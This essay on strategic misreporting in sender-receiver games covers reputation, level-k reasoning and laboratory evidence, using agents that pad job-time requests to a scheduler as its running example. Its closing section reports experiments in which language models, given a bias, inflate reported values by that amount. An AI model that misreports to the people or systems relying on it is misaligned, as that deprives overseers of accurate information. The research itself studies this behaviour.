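| 0.2 | 2 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.96 | 1.43 |

With 20% inflators and $\kappa=0.2$, accuracy-seeking senders add 1 to their reports, half of what inflators add. The receiver subtracts 1.2 from each report, so it reads accuracy-seeking senders' reports as 0.2 too low and inflators' reports as 0.8 too high. A dislike of lying keeps reports closer to the truth, but it also lets inflators permanently keep part of their advantage.

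Literal truth-tellers hold inflation down in much the same way. If they make up a share $q$ of all senders, and the accuracy-seeking senders have no lying cost, the accuracy-seeking senders settle on adding $pd/(p+q)$ to their reports. With as many literal truth-tellers as inflators, they add 1 and the receiver subtracts 1. The receiver then reads the accuracy-seeking senders correctly, but it reads the inflators 1 too high and the literal truth-tellers 1 too low. Kartik describes a model by Ying Chen in which some senders always tell the truth and some receivers always believe what they hear, but the remaining, strategic senders still exaggerate.

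The result depends on three assumptions. First, the receiver applies the same discount to everybody. If it could keep an accurate record for each sender, it would subtract nothing from the truthful ones, and they would have no reason to start inflating. Second, the prior is wide, so the receiver is equally suspicious of high and low reports. A scheduler that knew most jobs need about 10 hours would suspect a request for 20 more than a request for 8, so most of the discount would fall on agents with unusually long jobs. Third, the scale extends high enough for everyone to add 2.

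The most important assumption is that inflators always add the same amount. It fits senders like those in the one-sender model, whose best inflation doesn't depend on the discount. Inflators that face no penalty for lying and want the receiver's estimate to be 2 too high would add 2 plus whatever discount they expect, so the discount would grow by 0.4 every round and never settle.

### Is an inflated report a lie if everyone reads it correctly?

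On Sobel's definitions, a padded request is a lie but not a deception if the scheduler correctly infers the time actually needed. This depends, though, on the accepted meaning of "12 hours", and people can reasonably disagree about that once every agent on a cluster adds 2 hours to its requests.

The argument that an agent can honestly request 12 when it needs 10 is that words mean what a community uses them to mean. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes an "innocuous" practice in which speakers change their words to avoid a bad impression, and listeners work out what they meant and learn as much as before. On this view, a request for 12 on that cluster means 10, much as "excellent" means "adequate" in some letters of recommendation, and an agent that writes 10 is misusing the language.

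On the other side, Kartik counts a sender as lying whenever the literal content of its message is false, even if the receiver allows for it. He has a practical reason to hold literal meaning fixed, because lying costs depend on it. An auditor who compares the request with the job's log will find a 2-hour gap, whatever the local custom. The number will also mislead a new user who takes it at face value, or an analyst who adds up the requests to decide how many machines to buy.

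The defense by convention is probably stronger for words like "excellent" than for hours. The standard for "excellent" can drift until no other standard remains, but an hour has a fixed length, and the scheduler uses the ordinary meaning when it stops a job at the end of its grant. The defense also requires that everyone read the reports correctly, which in the illustrative model is true only in the limit. After three rounds the receiver still overestimates inflators by 0.82, and if lying carries a penalty, some of that error never goes away. While the receiver still misreads reports, two agents may add almost the same amount, one to correct a misreading and the other to cause one. One way to tell them apart is that an agent seeking accuracy would not mind if the receiver learned exactly how much it had added.

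### Withholding advice that a biased advisor would also give

Morris is mainly concerned with cases where listeners can't recover what the speaker meant, so the adjustment destroys information. One of his examples is a Cold War foreign-policy analyst who favored better relations with Cuba but wasn't soft on communism and didn't want to seem it. Recommending better relations would have made people trust the analyst less on everything else. Something similar could happen on the cluster if an agent's job really needs 40 hours but most requests that long are padded. The agent might ask for 30 to protect its credibility, and lose the job when the time runs out.

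In Morris's model, an advisor and a decision maker meet twice. At each meeting the state of the world is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The advisor sees a signal that is correct with probability $\gamma$ and sends the message 0 or 1. The decision maker's loss is the squared distance between their action and the state, so their best action equals the probability they assign to state 1. With probability $\lambda$ the advisor is good and wants exactly what the decision maker wants. Otherwise the advisor is bad and always wants a higher action. Both learn the true state after each decision.

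At the second meeting nobody has a reputation left to protect. The good advisor reports the signal truthfully and the bad one always sends 1. A message of 0 can only come from a good advisor, so the decision maker chooses $1-\gamma$. After a message of 1 they choose

$$\frac{1-\lambda+\lambda\gamma}{2-\lambda}.$$

Suppose signals are correct 75% of the time and a bad advisor always makes the same report. When the decision maker hears that report, the probability that it is true is 0.58 if they think the advisor has a 50% chance of being good, and 0.70 if they put that chance at 90%. If they were certain the advisor was good, it would be 0.75. The good advisor therefore wants a good reputation only so that the decision maker will act on true advice later.

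Suppose the good advisor tells the truth at the first meeting. The bad advisor must then send 1 more often than the good one. Otherwise sending 1 would not harm an advisor's reputation, and the bad advisor would send it every time. So sending 1 always lowers the advisor's reputation, even when the message is correct. Take $\gamma=0.75$, $\lambda=0.5$ and a bad advisor who cares equally about both meetings and therefore always sends 1. The reputation of an advisor who sends 1 falls from 50% to 43% if the message turns out to be right, and to 20% if it turns out to be wrong. The reputation of an advisor who sends 0 rises to 100%, even if the state turns out to be 1.

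With these numbers, Morris's formulas imply that when a good advisor sees the signal 1, telling the truth lowers the expected loss from the first decision by 0.22 but raises the expected loss from an equally important second decision by about 0.019. The advisor will therefore tell the truth unless the second decision matters at least roughly 12 times as much as the first. That is a high threshold for a single later decision, but a regular advisor may advise on many later decisions. Morris finds that a longer relationship has mixed effects, because it also gives a truthful advisor more time to earn trust. In some cases no informative equilibrium exists even if the good advisor is extremely patient.

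Past the threshold, as good advisors send 0 more often regardless of their signal, the decision maker learns less from a 0 and responds to it less. A false 0 then does less damage to the current decision, so good advisors have even less reason to avoid it. A message of 1 also becomes stronger evidence of bias, and the bad advisor gains less from sending it because the decision maker hardly believes it. Morris proves that if the second decision matters enough relative to the first, the first message conveys nothing in any equilibrium. Good advisors most want to distinguish themselves from bad ones in these cases, but their efforts to do so leave the decision maker unable to tell them apart.

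Decision makers can still benefit from paying attention to reputation. Concern for reputation can make a bad advisor give less biased advice, and it can help the decision maker learn whom to trust. Morris shows that these two benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of good advice. When the present decision matters more than the later one, there is an equilibrium in which the good advisor tells the truth. In that equilibrium, paying attention to reputation only helps.

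People respond to this kind of suspicion. In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh had 80 students play a game in which an expert knew which of two projects was better for a client. The client could take either project or an outside option that earned the expert nothing. Unbiased experts earned the same from both projects, while biased ones earned twice as much from project A as from project B. When clients knew that the expert was unbiased, experts recommended B in 10% of the cases where A was better. When clients knew only that the expert had a 50% chance of being biased, unbiased experts recommended B in 51% of those cases.

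These figures come from the last five of ten rounds, and the experts learned the tactic gradually. The clients didn't seem to notice. They accepted 72% of the recommendations for B in those rounds, when 66% would have been best for them. The experiment supports Morris's claim that suspicion of one answer drives unbiased experts to give the other. It doesn't show that people who care about the client will do this, because even the unbiased experts gained whenever a client accepted their advice. Their reward was also an immediate sale instead of future trust.

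### The good mechanic whom nobody hires

In Morris's model, the decision maker has to listen to the advisor. The damage can be worse when clients can stay away. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) gives the example of a car mechanic whose concern about looking good destroys all the gains from trade. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out the argument in detail.

Each car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The motorist's payoff is $u$ from the right repair and $-w$ from the wrong one, where $w > u$. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist. A bad one replaces the engine every time. Each motorist comes once and can see which repairs the mechanic has done before, but not which ones the cars needed.

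Let $u=1$ and $w=2$, and suppose that motorists start out 99% sure that the mechanic is good. A good mechanic who always does the right repair replaces half the engines and a bad one replaces them all, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. The chance that the mechanic is bad is 56% after seven replacements in a row and 72% after eight. Motorists stay away once it passes two thirds.

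Suppose a good mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row, all of which needed replacing, and the eighth car also needs a new engine. Replacing it would end the business. Doing a tune-up instead would hurt both the customer and the mechanic, but it would prove that the mechanic is good, because bad mechanics never do tune-ups. If that proof brings in customers from then on, a mechanic who values each visit at more than 75% of the one before will do the tune-up.

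The eighth customer can foresee that a good mechanic will do a tune-up and a bad one will replace the engine, whatever the car needs. Either repair has an even chance of being right, which is worth −0.5 to the customer on average, so the customer stays away. This means the business would end with the seventh replacement. The seventh customer can then expect a good mechanic to do a tune-up even if the car doesn't need one, and stays away too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first. Nobody ever hires the mechanic, although every customer is 99% sure that the mechanic is good and would hire one who was certain to be.

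This version assumes that customers always hire a mechanic who has proved to be good. Without that assumption, customers may sometimes hire the mechanic, but Wolitzky shows that the good mechanic's average payoff still falls to zero as the mechanic becomes more patient.

*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) identifies the features that produce this result. Clients can decline to take part, and when they do, later clients learn nothing new about the expert. Anything the expert does that would attract clients also has some chance of looking like a sign of bias. The result holds even if later motorists find out whether past repairs worked, as long as that information is imperfect. A scheduler that has to answer every request is better off than the motorists because it keeps collecting evidence about the agents it distrusts.

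Limiting how much of the past people can see does little to help. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* (*Economic Inquiry*) examines motorists who see only recent repairs. The market still collapses if they can see far enough back, and it survives with a shorter record only because they never learn enough to change their decisions.

### When truth-telling survives

These results depend on who the advisors might be and what else the decision maker wants to know about them. Morris assumes everyone knows which way a bad advisor leans. If bad advisors are equally likely to lean either way and only two messages are possible, neither message is more suspicious, so the good advisor can tell the truth. With more possible messages, Morris expects advisors to cluster around the middle.

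Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, tested a version with two messages and equally likely opposite biases. An advisor drew balls from a hidden pot over several periods and recommended a guess about the pot's color. In theory, a guesser with no other information should always follow the advice. Participants followed it only about 75% of the time, and less often when the advisor had changed the recommendation or had repeated the same one many times. So an honest advisor may face distrust even where the theory predicts none. Participants more often followed automated advisors, which the experimenters had programmed to act as the theory prescribes. They may have trusted machines more, or they may have responded to how these advisors behaved.

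Advisors who value telling the truth for its own sake also change the outcome. Morris notes that a good advisor of this kind loses a fixed amount of utility by lying. This loss doesn't shrink as other advisors start to lie, so good and bad advisors are more likely to remain distinguishable. Ely and colleagues add mechanics who always do the right repair, whatever it does to their reputation. With the payoffs used above, a motorist will hire a mechanic who has more than a one-third chance, in the motorist's view, of being this type. But if both these committed honest mechanics and the bad ones are rare, the market recovers only when the honest ones vastly outnumber the bad ones.

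The decision maker may also want to know how competent the advisor is. *Good Lies* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2017) studies advisors whose ability and integrity are both uncertain. Being right is evidence of ability, so an advisor who cares enough about being rehired may report truthfully, whether biased or not. Strong concern for reputation, which silences Morris's advisor, can therefore support truth-telling in this model. However, the unbiased advisor in *Good Lies* cares only about fees, so the model shows how ambition can keep advisors honest but omits the wish to help that Morris's result depends on.

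If all advisors in this model report what they see, the decision maker learns who is competent but not who is biased. When most advisors are competent and the later decisions matter more, the decision maker can do better if biased advisors sometimes lie, because their lies tend to turn out wrong and get them dismissed. Lies by unbiased advisors can occasionally help too. Pavesi and Scotti give the example of a patient who switches doctors whenever one recommends a treatment that a biased doctor would profit from. An unbiased doctor then never recommends it, even when the patient needs it. The patient gets worse advice now but is more likely to have an unbiased doctor when a more serious illness comes.

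An unbiased advisor may even lie by giving the answer that sounds biased. *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) extends Morris's model to three meetings and adds advisors who always tell the truth. A biased advisor may then give truthful, unsuspicious answers early on to pass for one of them. The unbiased advisor can sometimes distinguish itself from the biased one by falsely giving the biased-sounding answer, though not when there are only two meetings. A willingness to say unpopular things therefore isn't always good evidence of honesty.

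Morris says that reputation could enforce truth-telling if advisors could prove afterwards what signal they had seen. But *Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach, 2025) shows that proof isn't always enough when the decision maker can't tell whether an advisor has found anything. In its model, advisors can hide a finding but can't forge one. If biased advisors are more likely to come across a certain kind of evidence, perhaps because they look harder for it, producing that evidence suggests bias. Advisors who care enough about their reputation will then keep quiet, even when biased advisors, unbiased advisors and the decision maker would all prefer the action that the evidence supports. Full disclosure becomes possible if advisors commit publicly, before they see the data, to reveal whatever they find, and refusing to commit would then itself look suspicious.

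Laboratory tests of the mechanic's story have also had mixed results. Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), in *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, varied whether short-term players could see a long-term player's past choices. Reputation was seldom harmful, and when it conflicted with concern for the other player, long-term players usually acted on that concern. Soraperra, Suvorov and colleagues (2019), in *Doing Bad to Look Good*, used a simpler game in which sellers earned more from a major repair and buyers knew that most cars needed only a minor one. Sellers rarely did harm just to look good, but they did so more often when buyers could reward them. When buyers could identify the seller and later share money with them, sellers who knew that a major repair was necessary did the minor one 34% of the time, which cost both sides money at that point. When buyers could identify the seller but not reward them,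 the figure was 4%.

Some people tell the truth even when incentives favor lying. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, reporters wanted evaluators to think they were well informed. They were more truthful when theory predicted it, but a large fraction of reports were true even when truth wasn't the best response. The reputation at stake was for knowledge, so the result bears only indirectly on advisors who fear looking biased. Still, it suggests that models in which every sender responds fully to incentives will overstate how far distortion spreads among people.

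## What changes when agents reason only a few steps ahead?

In equilibrium, every agent predicts the others correctly. Agents that meet for the first time have no record to learn from, so they must predict one another by reasoning, and people tend to stop after a few steps. Level-k models represent this by assuming that each agent best responds to others it believes reason one step less than it does.

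Crawford starts the chain of reasoning about reports with a sender that tells the truth and a receiver that believes it. He argues that people who get a message, even from an enemy, first work out what it literally means and only then think about the sender's motives. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* cites truth-default theory, which also holds that people assume others are telling the truth.

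### Each step adds the bias

Suppose a job needs 10 hours, but its agent wants 12 and faces no penalty for misreporting. A level-0 sender reports 10, and a level-0 scheduler grants the hours reported. A level-1 sender expects a level-0 scheduler, so it adds its 2-hour bias and reports 12. A level-1 scheduler expects a level-1 sender and subtracts 2. A level-2 sender expects that subtraction and reports 14, and a level-2 scheduler subtracts 4. In general, with a bias of $b$, a level-$k$ sender adds $kb$ and a level-$k$ receiver subtracts $kb$.

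In this numbering, a sender expects the receiver to be one level below it, while a receiver expects the sender to be at its own level. Other papers number the levels differently, some starting at −1, so "level 2" may not mean the same thing across papers.

The table shows how many hours the scheduler grants for each pair of levels.

| Sender | Level-0 scheduler | Level-1 scheduler | Level-2 scheduler | Level-3 scheduler |
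|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0, reports 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Level 1, reports 12 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Level 2, reports 14 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Level 3, reports 16 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 10 |

The scheduler gets the right answer when it and the sender reason at the same level. A sender exactly one level ahead gets the 12 hours it wants, but a sender two levels ahead gets 14, more than it wanted, so a larger lead over the scheduler doesn't always help the sender.

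When the scheduler reasons more levels ahead than the sender, both lose. A level-2 scheduler reads an honest request for 10 hours as a need for 6, and kills the job at hour 6. If each side's loss is the squared distance between the grant and what it wants, the scheduler loses 4 whether it is one level too trusting or one level too suspicious, but the sender loses nothing in the first case and 16 in the second. On the cluster, a grant that is too short wastes the whole run, so a scheduler that is unsure of a sender's level should lean towards trust.

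A true message can deceive a suspicious reader. Crawford gives an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The fleeing general Cao Cao must choose between an easy road and an awful one. His pursuer, Kongming, waits on the awful road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao assumes the fires are a bluff, takes that road and gets caught. Crawford puts Kongming at level 3 and Cao Cao at level 2.

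### Sophisticated players among limited ones

Some agents may know that others reason only a few steps ahead, and take advantage of it. Crawford (2003) modeled this in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, using D-Day as an example. In 1944 the Allies placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an invasion at Calais, and then landed in Normandy.

The slides *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* give payoffs for the game. The Allies gain 2 by attacking an undefended Calais, gain 1 by attacking an undefended Normandy, and lose 1 if they attack the place the Germans defend. The Germans' payoffs are the reverse. Because the two sides' interests are directly opposed, messages carry no information in equilibrium. These payoffs imply that the Allies attack Calais 40% of the time, the Germans defend it 60% of the time, and the Allies gain 0.2 on average.

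Some players may be limited, meaning that they reason only a few steps ahead. Limited attackers announce Normandy if they expect the enemy to believe the message, and Calais if they expect the enemy to assume the opposite. Either way, they are sure the trick will work, so they attack Calais, the bigger prize. Sophisticated players know how common each kind of player is and choose the best response to that mix.

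Suppose 45% of defenders believe the message, 30% assume the opposite and 25% are sophisticated. Among attackers, 45% expect to be believed, 30% expect defenders to assume the opposite and 25% are sophisticated. Sophisticated defenders guard Calais whatever they hear, because most attackers are going there. A sophisticated attacker who announces Calais and lands in Normandy therefore beats both the believers and the sophisticated defenders, gaining 0.40 on average, compared with 0.35 for announcing Normandy and attacking Calais. So the sophisticated attacker chooses Normandy, the less valuable target, as the Allies did. Although sophisticated defenders lose to this trick, guarding Calais is still their better bet, even knowing that some attackers will land in Normandy.

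Announcing Calais and landing in Normandy works only while sophisticated attackers are uncommon. If too many of them do it, sophisticated defenders will stop guarding Calais after that announcement. Crawford shows that when sophisticated players are common enough in both roles, they have to choose at random, and the outcome is the same as if nobody could send messages. The working-paper version of *Lying for Strategic Advantage* concludes that rational players' strategies then protect everyone from exploitation, including players with limited reasoning, who are at risk when only a few others are sophisticated.

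### A share of honest senders or trusting receivers

Agents on a cluster share some of the scheduler's interests. Ying Chen's model (2011), which mixes literal-minded players with strategic ones, covers this kind of partial conflict, as does an earlier model by Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani (2007). A simple version, with no penalty for lying and no upper limit to the scale, shows how the literal-minded players affect everyone else's messages.

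Suppose a share $h$ of receivers believe every report, and the others subtract $D$. The sender can't tell which kind it faces. If it adds $x$ to the true value, its expected loss is

$$h(x-b)^2+(1-h)(x-D-b)^2,$$

which is smallest when $x=b+(1-h)D$. Receivers who reason fully set $D=x$, so

$$x=\frac{b}{h}.$$

Inflation is therefore larger when trusting receivers are rarer. Trusting receivers restrain the sender because the sender doesn't want a grant that is far too large. If a sender that wants 12 hours claimed 50 and the scheduler believed it, the sender would have to keep or pay for all 50. The share $h$ of trusting receivers plays the same role as the lying cost $k$ in Kartik's model, where inflation was $b/k$.

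Literal truth-tellers among the senders have a similar effect. Suppose they make up a share $q$ of senders, and every receiver reasons fully and has a wide prior. Each remaining sender inflates the report by $x=D+b$, where $D$ is the receivers' discount and $b$ is the sender's bias. The discount equals the average inflation, $D=(1-q)x$, so $x=b/q$. The next table uses a bias of 2 and shows each of the two cases separately.

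| Literal-minded share | Strategic senders add | Trusting receivers overestimate by | Receivers underestimate honest senders by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 20% | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 5% | 40 | 40 | 38 |

The inflation is the same in both cases, but it harms different players. When some receivers are trusting, the others read every report correctly and only the trusting ones are misled. When some senders are honest, the strategic senders get exactly the 2 extra hours they want, and the honest ones lose out. Each honest agent that starts to inflate leaves the remaining honest agents worse off.

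On a real scale with a maximum, nobody could add 40, and high claims would bunch at the top, as they do in Kartik's model. The calculation also assumes that everyone who isn't literal-minded knows the exact shares.

### How people report in the laboratory

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's theory with five possible true values, and let the sender's message name any combination of them. As the theory predicts, senders conveyed less when their interests differed more from the receivers', and average payoffs were close to those in the most informative equilibrium. But senders revealed more than they would in that equilibrium, and receivers relied on the messages more than they would in it, a pattern economists call overcommunication.

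Joseph Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer (2010) simplified the game and tracked senders' eye movements. They based the scenario on Henry Blodget, a Merrill Lynch analyst who rated shares from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell) and gave no internet share a 4 or a 5 between 1999 and 2001. The true value, the sender's message and the receiver's action were each a whole number from 1 to 5. The receiver wanted the action to match the true value, while the sender wanted it to be higher than the true value by 0, 1 or 2, a bias that both players knew.

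Messages can't go above 5, so senders who reason more steps ahead send 5 for more values. With a bias of 1, level-1 senders with values from 1 to 5 send 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, while level-2 senders send 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. With a bias of 2, a level-3 sender sends 5 whatever the value, as in a babbling equilibrium, so a few steps of reasoning are enough to reach equilibrium on this scale.

Wang and his coauthors found that when the bias was 0, senders told the truth and receivers believed them. With a bias of 1 or 2, senders exaggerated, but less than in equilibrium, and their messages still rose with the true value. Receivers chose higher actions than were best for them given how senders behaved. Level-k reasoning accounts for all of these results, because it starts from honest senders or trusting receivers, and each level keeps some of that honesty or trust.

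In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) repeated the experiment with 118 students at National Taiwan University. Each played 20 rounds with randomly changing partners. A player earned 110 points when the action exactly matched their target and 57 when it missed by 2. The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium.

| Bias | Correlation of true value and action: equilibrium | Observed | Receiver's average payoff: equilibrium | Observed | Sender's average payoff: equilibrium | Observed |
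|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 110 | 109.1 | 110 | 109.1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 91.4 | 88.7 | 87.4 | 81.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.24 | 80.8 | 78.3 | 49.0 | 40.6 |

Overcommunication appeared only with a bias of 2. With a bias of 1, actions followed the true values less closely than in equilibrium, perhaps because people at different levels of reasoning misread one another.

With a bias of 2, receivers averaged 78.3 points, less than the 80.8 they would have averaged by ignoring every message and always choosing 3. They lost points by misreading the messages, which did contain useful information. Hsieh and Wang calculated that the best response to their senders was to choose 4 after a message of 5, 3 after a 4, and 2 after anything lower.

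Hsieh and Wang also estimated each sender's level, classing 14% as level 0, 39% as level 1 and 47% as level 2. Their method didn't allow for level 3, and a separate attempt to find level-3 senders moved 12% of all senders up from level 2. These labels are rough. When they redrew each sender's rounds at random 1,000 times, only 41% of senders kept their label in at least 95% of the redraws.

If agents on the cluster had the same mixture of levels and a bias of 2 hours, they would add about 2.7 hours on average. A scheduler with a wide prior that applies a single discount to every report should then subtract 2.7 hours. Even if it knew the mixture exactly, its estimates would be 1.3 hours too high for level-2 senders, 0.7 too low for level-1 senders and 2.7 too low for honest ones.

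A person's level also seems to depend on the game. The same students later played a simpler version with only three values, in which 63% of senders were at level 2 and 25% at level 1. Hsieh and Wang suggest that senders expected their partners to think further in the simpler game. Practice may also have contributed, since the simpler game always came second, but behavior changed little between the first and second halves of either game.

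Practice seems to have mattered a great deal in another experiment. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders reported at the same time to one receiver who didn't know either sender's bias, and the range of possible values was large. Senders exaggerated from the start and did so more as the rounds went on, and communication broke down.

Level-k reasoning and a model in which senders learn from their opponents' past behavior each explain only part of this result. Minozzi and Woon describe the senders as naive exaggerators. They knew they had to exaggerate but did so too little, and they adjusted too little to their own bias and their opponents' past behavior. The experiment differs from the Taiwanese one in the number of senders, the secrecy of their biases and the size of the scale, so it is unclear which of these made communication unravel.

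### Limited reasoning or dislike of lying?

People might also reveal too much because they dislike lying. This dislike produces inflated but informative messages, just as limited reasoning does, so the correlations above can't distinguish the two explanations. If agents interact repeatedly, though, mistaken beliefs about others should fade with experience, while a dislike of lying may persist.

*Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) reports an experiment designed to separate preferences from strategic thinking. In the main version, 160 students in Hong Kong played in teams of two, and teammates had to write down what they expected the other side to do and why they favored a message. A sender team saw a color, blue or green, and could tell a receiver team "blue", "green" or "either". If the color was blue, both sides wanted the same action. If it was green, the senders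 earned 10 when the receivers worked out the truth, 30 when the receivers acted as if it were blue, and 50 when the receivers played safe. In equilibrium, the receivers learn nothing and always play safe.

Receivers earned 57.6 points on average, compared with 50 in equilibrium, so senders revealed too much. But 85% of messages were best responses to what the sender expected the receivers to do. Only 7% of senders expected the receivers to ignore the message, as they would in equilibrium. Of the written comments, 95% mentioned money and 6% mentioned honesty for its own sake.

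The green cases are the best test, because the two sides' interests conflict there. Only 6% of messages in those cases were truths that were unprofitable given the sender's own expectations, while 24% were unprofitable lies. If a dislike of lying were the main cause, unprofitable truths should have been far more common than unprofitable lies.

This favors limited reasoning, but honesty was easy in this game because a sender who saw green and expected a trusting receiver earned the most by truthfully saying "either". In a second game, which had no such vague message, senders announced which of two moves they would make and wanted the receiver to guess wrong. There, 34% of choices combined a truthful announcement with a move that didn't fit the sender's expectations, although only 8% of comments mentioned honesty.

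The students also reported the lower of two dice rolls. They earned more for reporting higher numbers and had nobody to mislead. They told the truth 28% of the time and falsely claimed the maximum 58% of the time. Senders who told the truth about the dice sent true messages more often in the color game (89%, compared with 75% for the others), though the difference was statistically clear only when "either" counted as true. Some people therefore seem to avoid outright lies in both settings without feeling obliged to be fully informative.

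Limited reasoning probably explains most of the excess honesty in the color game, and a dislike of lying also contributes for a minority. Their relative importance might change when the stakes are higher or when a lie is the only profitable message.

### Agents that model one another

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates a buyer and a seller that explicitly model each other, to different depths. The buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller infers from this which fruit the buyer prefers and sets prices for a second round. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. The buyer's first choice works like a report to the seller, but making it takes effort because the buyer has to walk to the fruit.

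The simplest buyer ignores the seller and takes whichever fruit is worth more after accounting for the walk. The simplest seller assumes it faces this buyer. If the buyer walks 8 steps for an apple, the apple must be worth at least 8 to the buyer, so the seller charges just under 8.

A buyer that models this seller starts to deceive. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and worth 0.5 to the buyer, while the orange is 9 steps away and worth 9.5. The simple buyer takes the orange and gains 0.5, then faces a price of about 9 for the next orange, so it ends up with about 1 in total. If it takes the apple, it loses 0.5, but the seller learns almost nothing about how much it likes oranges. If buyers never choose at random, the seller will then charge about 5 for the next orange, and the buyer ends up with about 4 in total.

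A seller that models the deceptive buyer becomes skeptical of choices that are easy to fake. It draws no conclusion when the buyer takes a very close fruit, because a deceptive buyer would take it whatever its preference. But it treats the choice of a distant fruit as stronger evidence than before, since only a buyer with a strong preference would now make that choice.

A buyer that models the skeptical seller has little room left for deception, and mostly behaves like the buyer two steps below it. So deeper modeling brought diminishing returns here, while the computation it requires grows exponentially with depth. The deception and distrust arose from each agent maximizing its own reward using a model of the other, not from explicit programming. Alon and colleagues point out that modeling others leads to deception only when the agents' interests also conflict.

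Distrust can also spread among agents that don't model anyone. In *When Less is More*, Vieira and Fontanari (2025) studied senders who gain only by misleading receivers. In their model, each player copies more successful players in the same role. Lying spreads while most receivers believe what they hear, and belief declines while most senders lie. Once believers are in the minority, truth-telling misleads more receivers than lying does, so it spreads again. In very large populations, the model predicts endless cycles. In simulations of finite populations, chance eventually leaves only one strategy in each role, and the role with less at stake is more likely to win.

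### Seeing deception that isn't there

An agent that always assumes its partner reasons one step less than it does will misread partners who reason even less, as the level-2 scheduler does when it reads an honest 10 as a 6. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* uses simulated agents to show that overly cautious players come to believe a sincere partner is trying to trick them, and do worse as a result. Alon (2023), in *Between prudence and paranoia*, reports an extreme case from a repeated bargaining game. Agents that modeled their partners very deeply took random choices as strategic and behaved as if paranoid.

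Shallow agents have the opposite weakness, because they can't represent a partner who thinks further ahead than they do. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) gives such agents an alarm. The agent compares its partner's behavior with what its own model predicts. If the two differ too much, the agent stops relying on the model and acts defensively, for example by refusing further deals even when that leaves it worse off. The agent doesn't need to understand how it is being deceived, and the threat of refusal discourages partners from trying to deceive it. Outcomes became more equal in both games tested. But an alarm that is too sensitive also makes an agent overestimate deception, even if the agent does no deep reasoning.

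More reasoning ability doesn't reliably protect a receiver. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mind Your Theory* that deciding how deeply to model someone is a separate step from reasoning at that depth. An agent could accurately work out what a level-3 sender would do and still be wrong to assume it faces one.

A scheduler learns more from trusting a padded request than from cutting an honest one. If it trusts a padded request for 12 hours and the job finishes at hour 10, it learns that the sender added 2 hours. If it cuts an honest request for 10 hours down to 6, it kills the job at hour 6 and learns only that the job needed more time. The job might have needed 7 hours or 10, so the scheduler can't tell whether the sender was honest.

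## Do language models distort what they report?

Language models misreport when a prompt gives them something to gain by it, but experiments differ greatly in how much a receiver can still learn from their reports. In one cheap-talk game, models mostly added a fixed amount to the true value, which a receiver can subtract. In another experiment, a model's stated confidence decided whether a user would hire it, and its reports lost much of their information. Both experiments spelled out the model's payoffs, so they show how models respond to stated incentives, but not which incentives models would bring to ordinary work.

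### The true value plus the bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had language models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each prompt included a true value between 0 and 1, the sender's bias and payoff, and a request for one short message to the receiver. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. They used three versions of the prompt: a neutral one, one instructing the model to maximize its own payoff, and one stating that accurate and honest communication was important.

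The researchers first tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. They gave each model 200 true values for every combination of bias and wording. Including some further conditions, they made 39,569 calls in total.

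The receiver was a statistical program rather than a person or model. It compared each model's messages with the true values and learned to estimate the values from the messages. The information score in the table measures how well these estimates identify which twentieth of the scale the true value falls in, from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. The models' scores exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the format rules in 16% of its messages.

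| Bias | Information in the most informative equilibrium | Information in the models' messages | Sender's loss in that equilibrium | Models' median loss as senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0327 | 0.0075 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0496 | 0.0163 |

With no bias, every model reported the true value exactly. With a bias, the models typically reported the true value plus the bias, so a sender with a true value of 0.40 and a bias of 0.12 would report 0.52. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. The receiver program learned to subtract the added amount, so the senders gained nothing by exaggerating.

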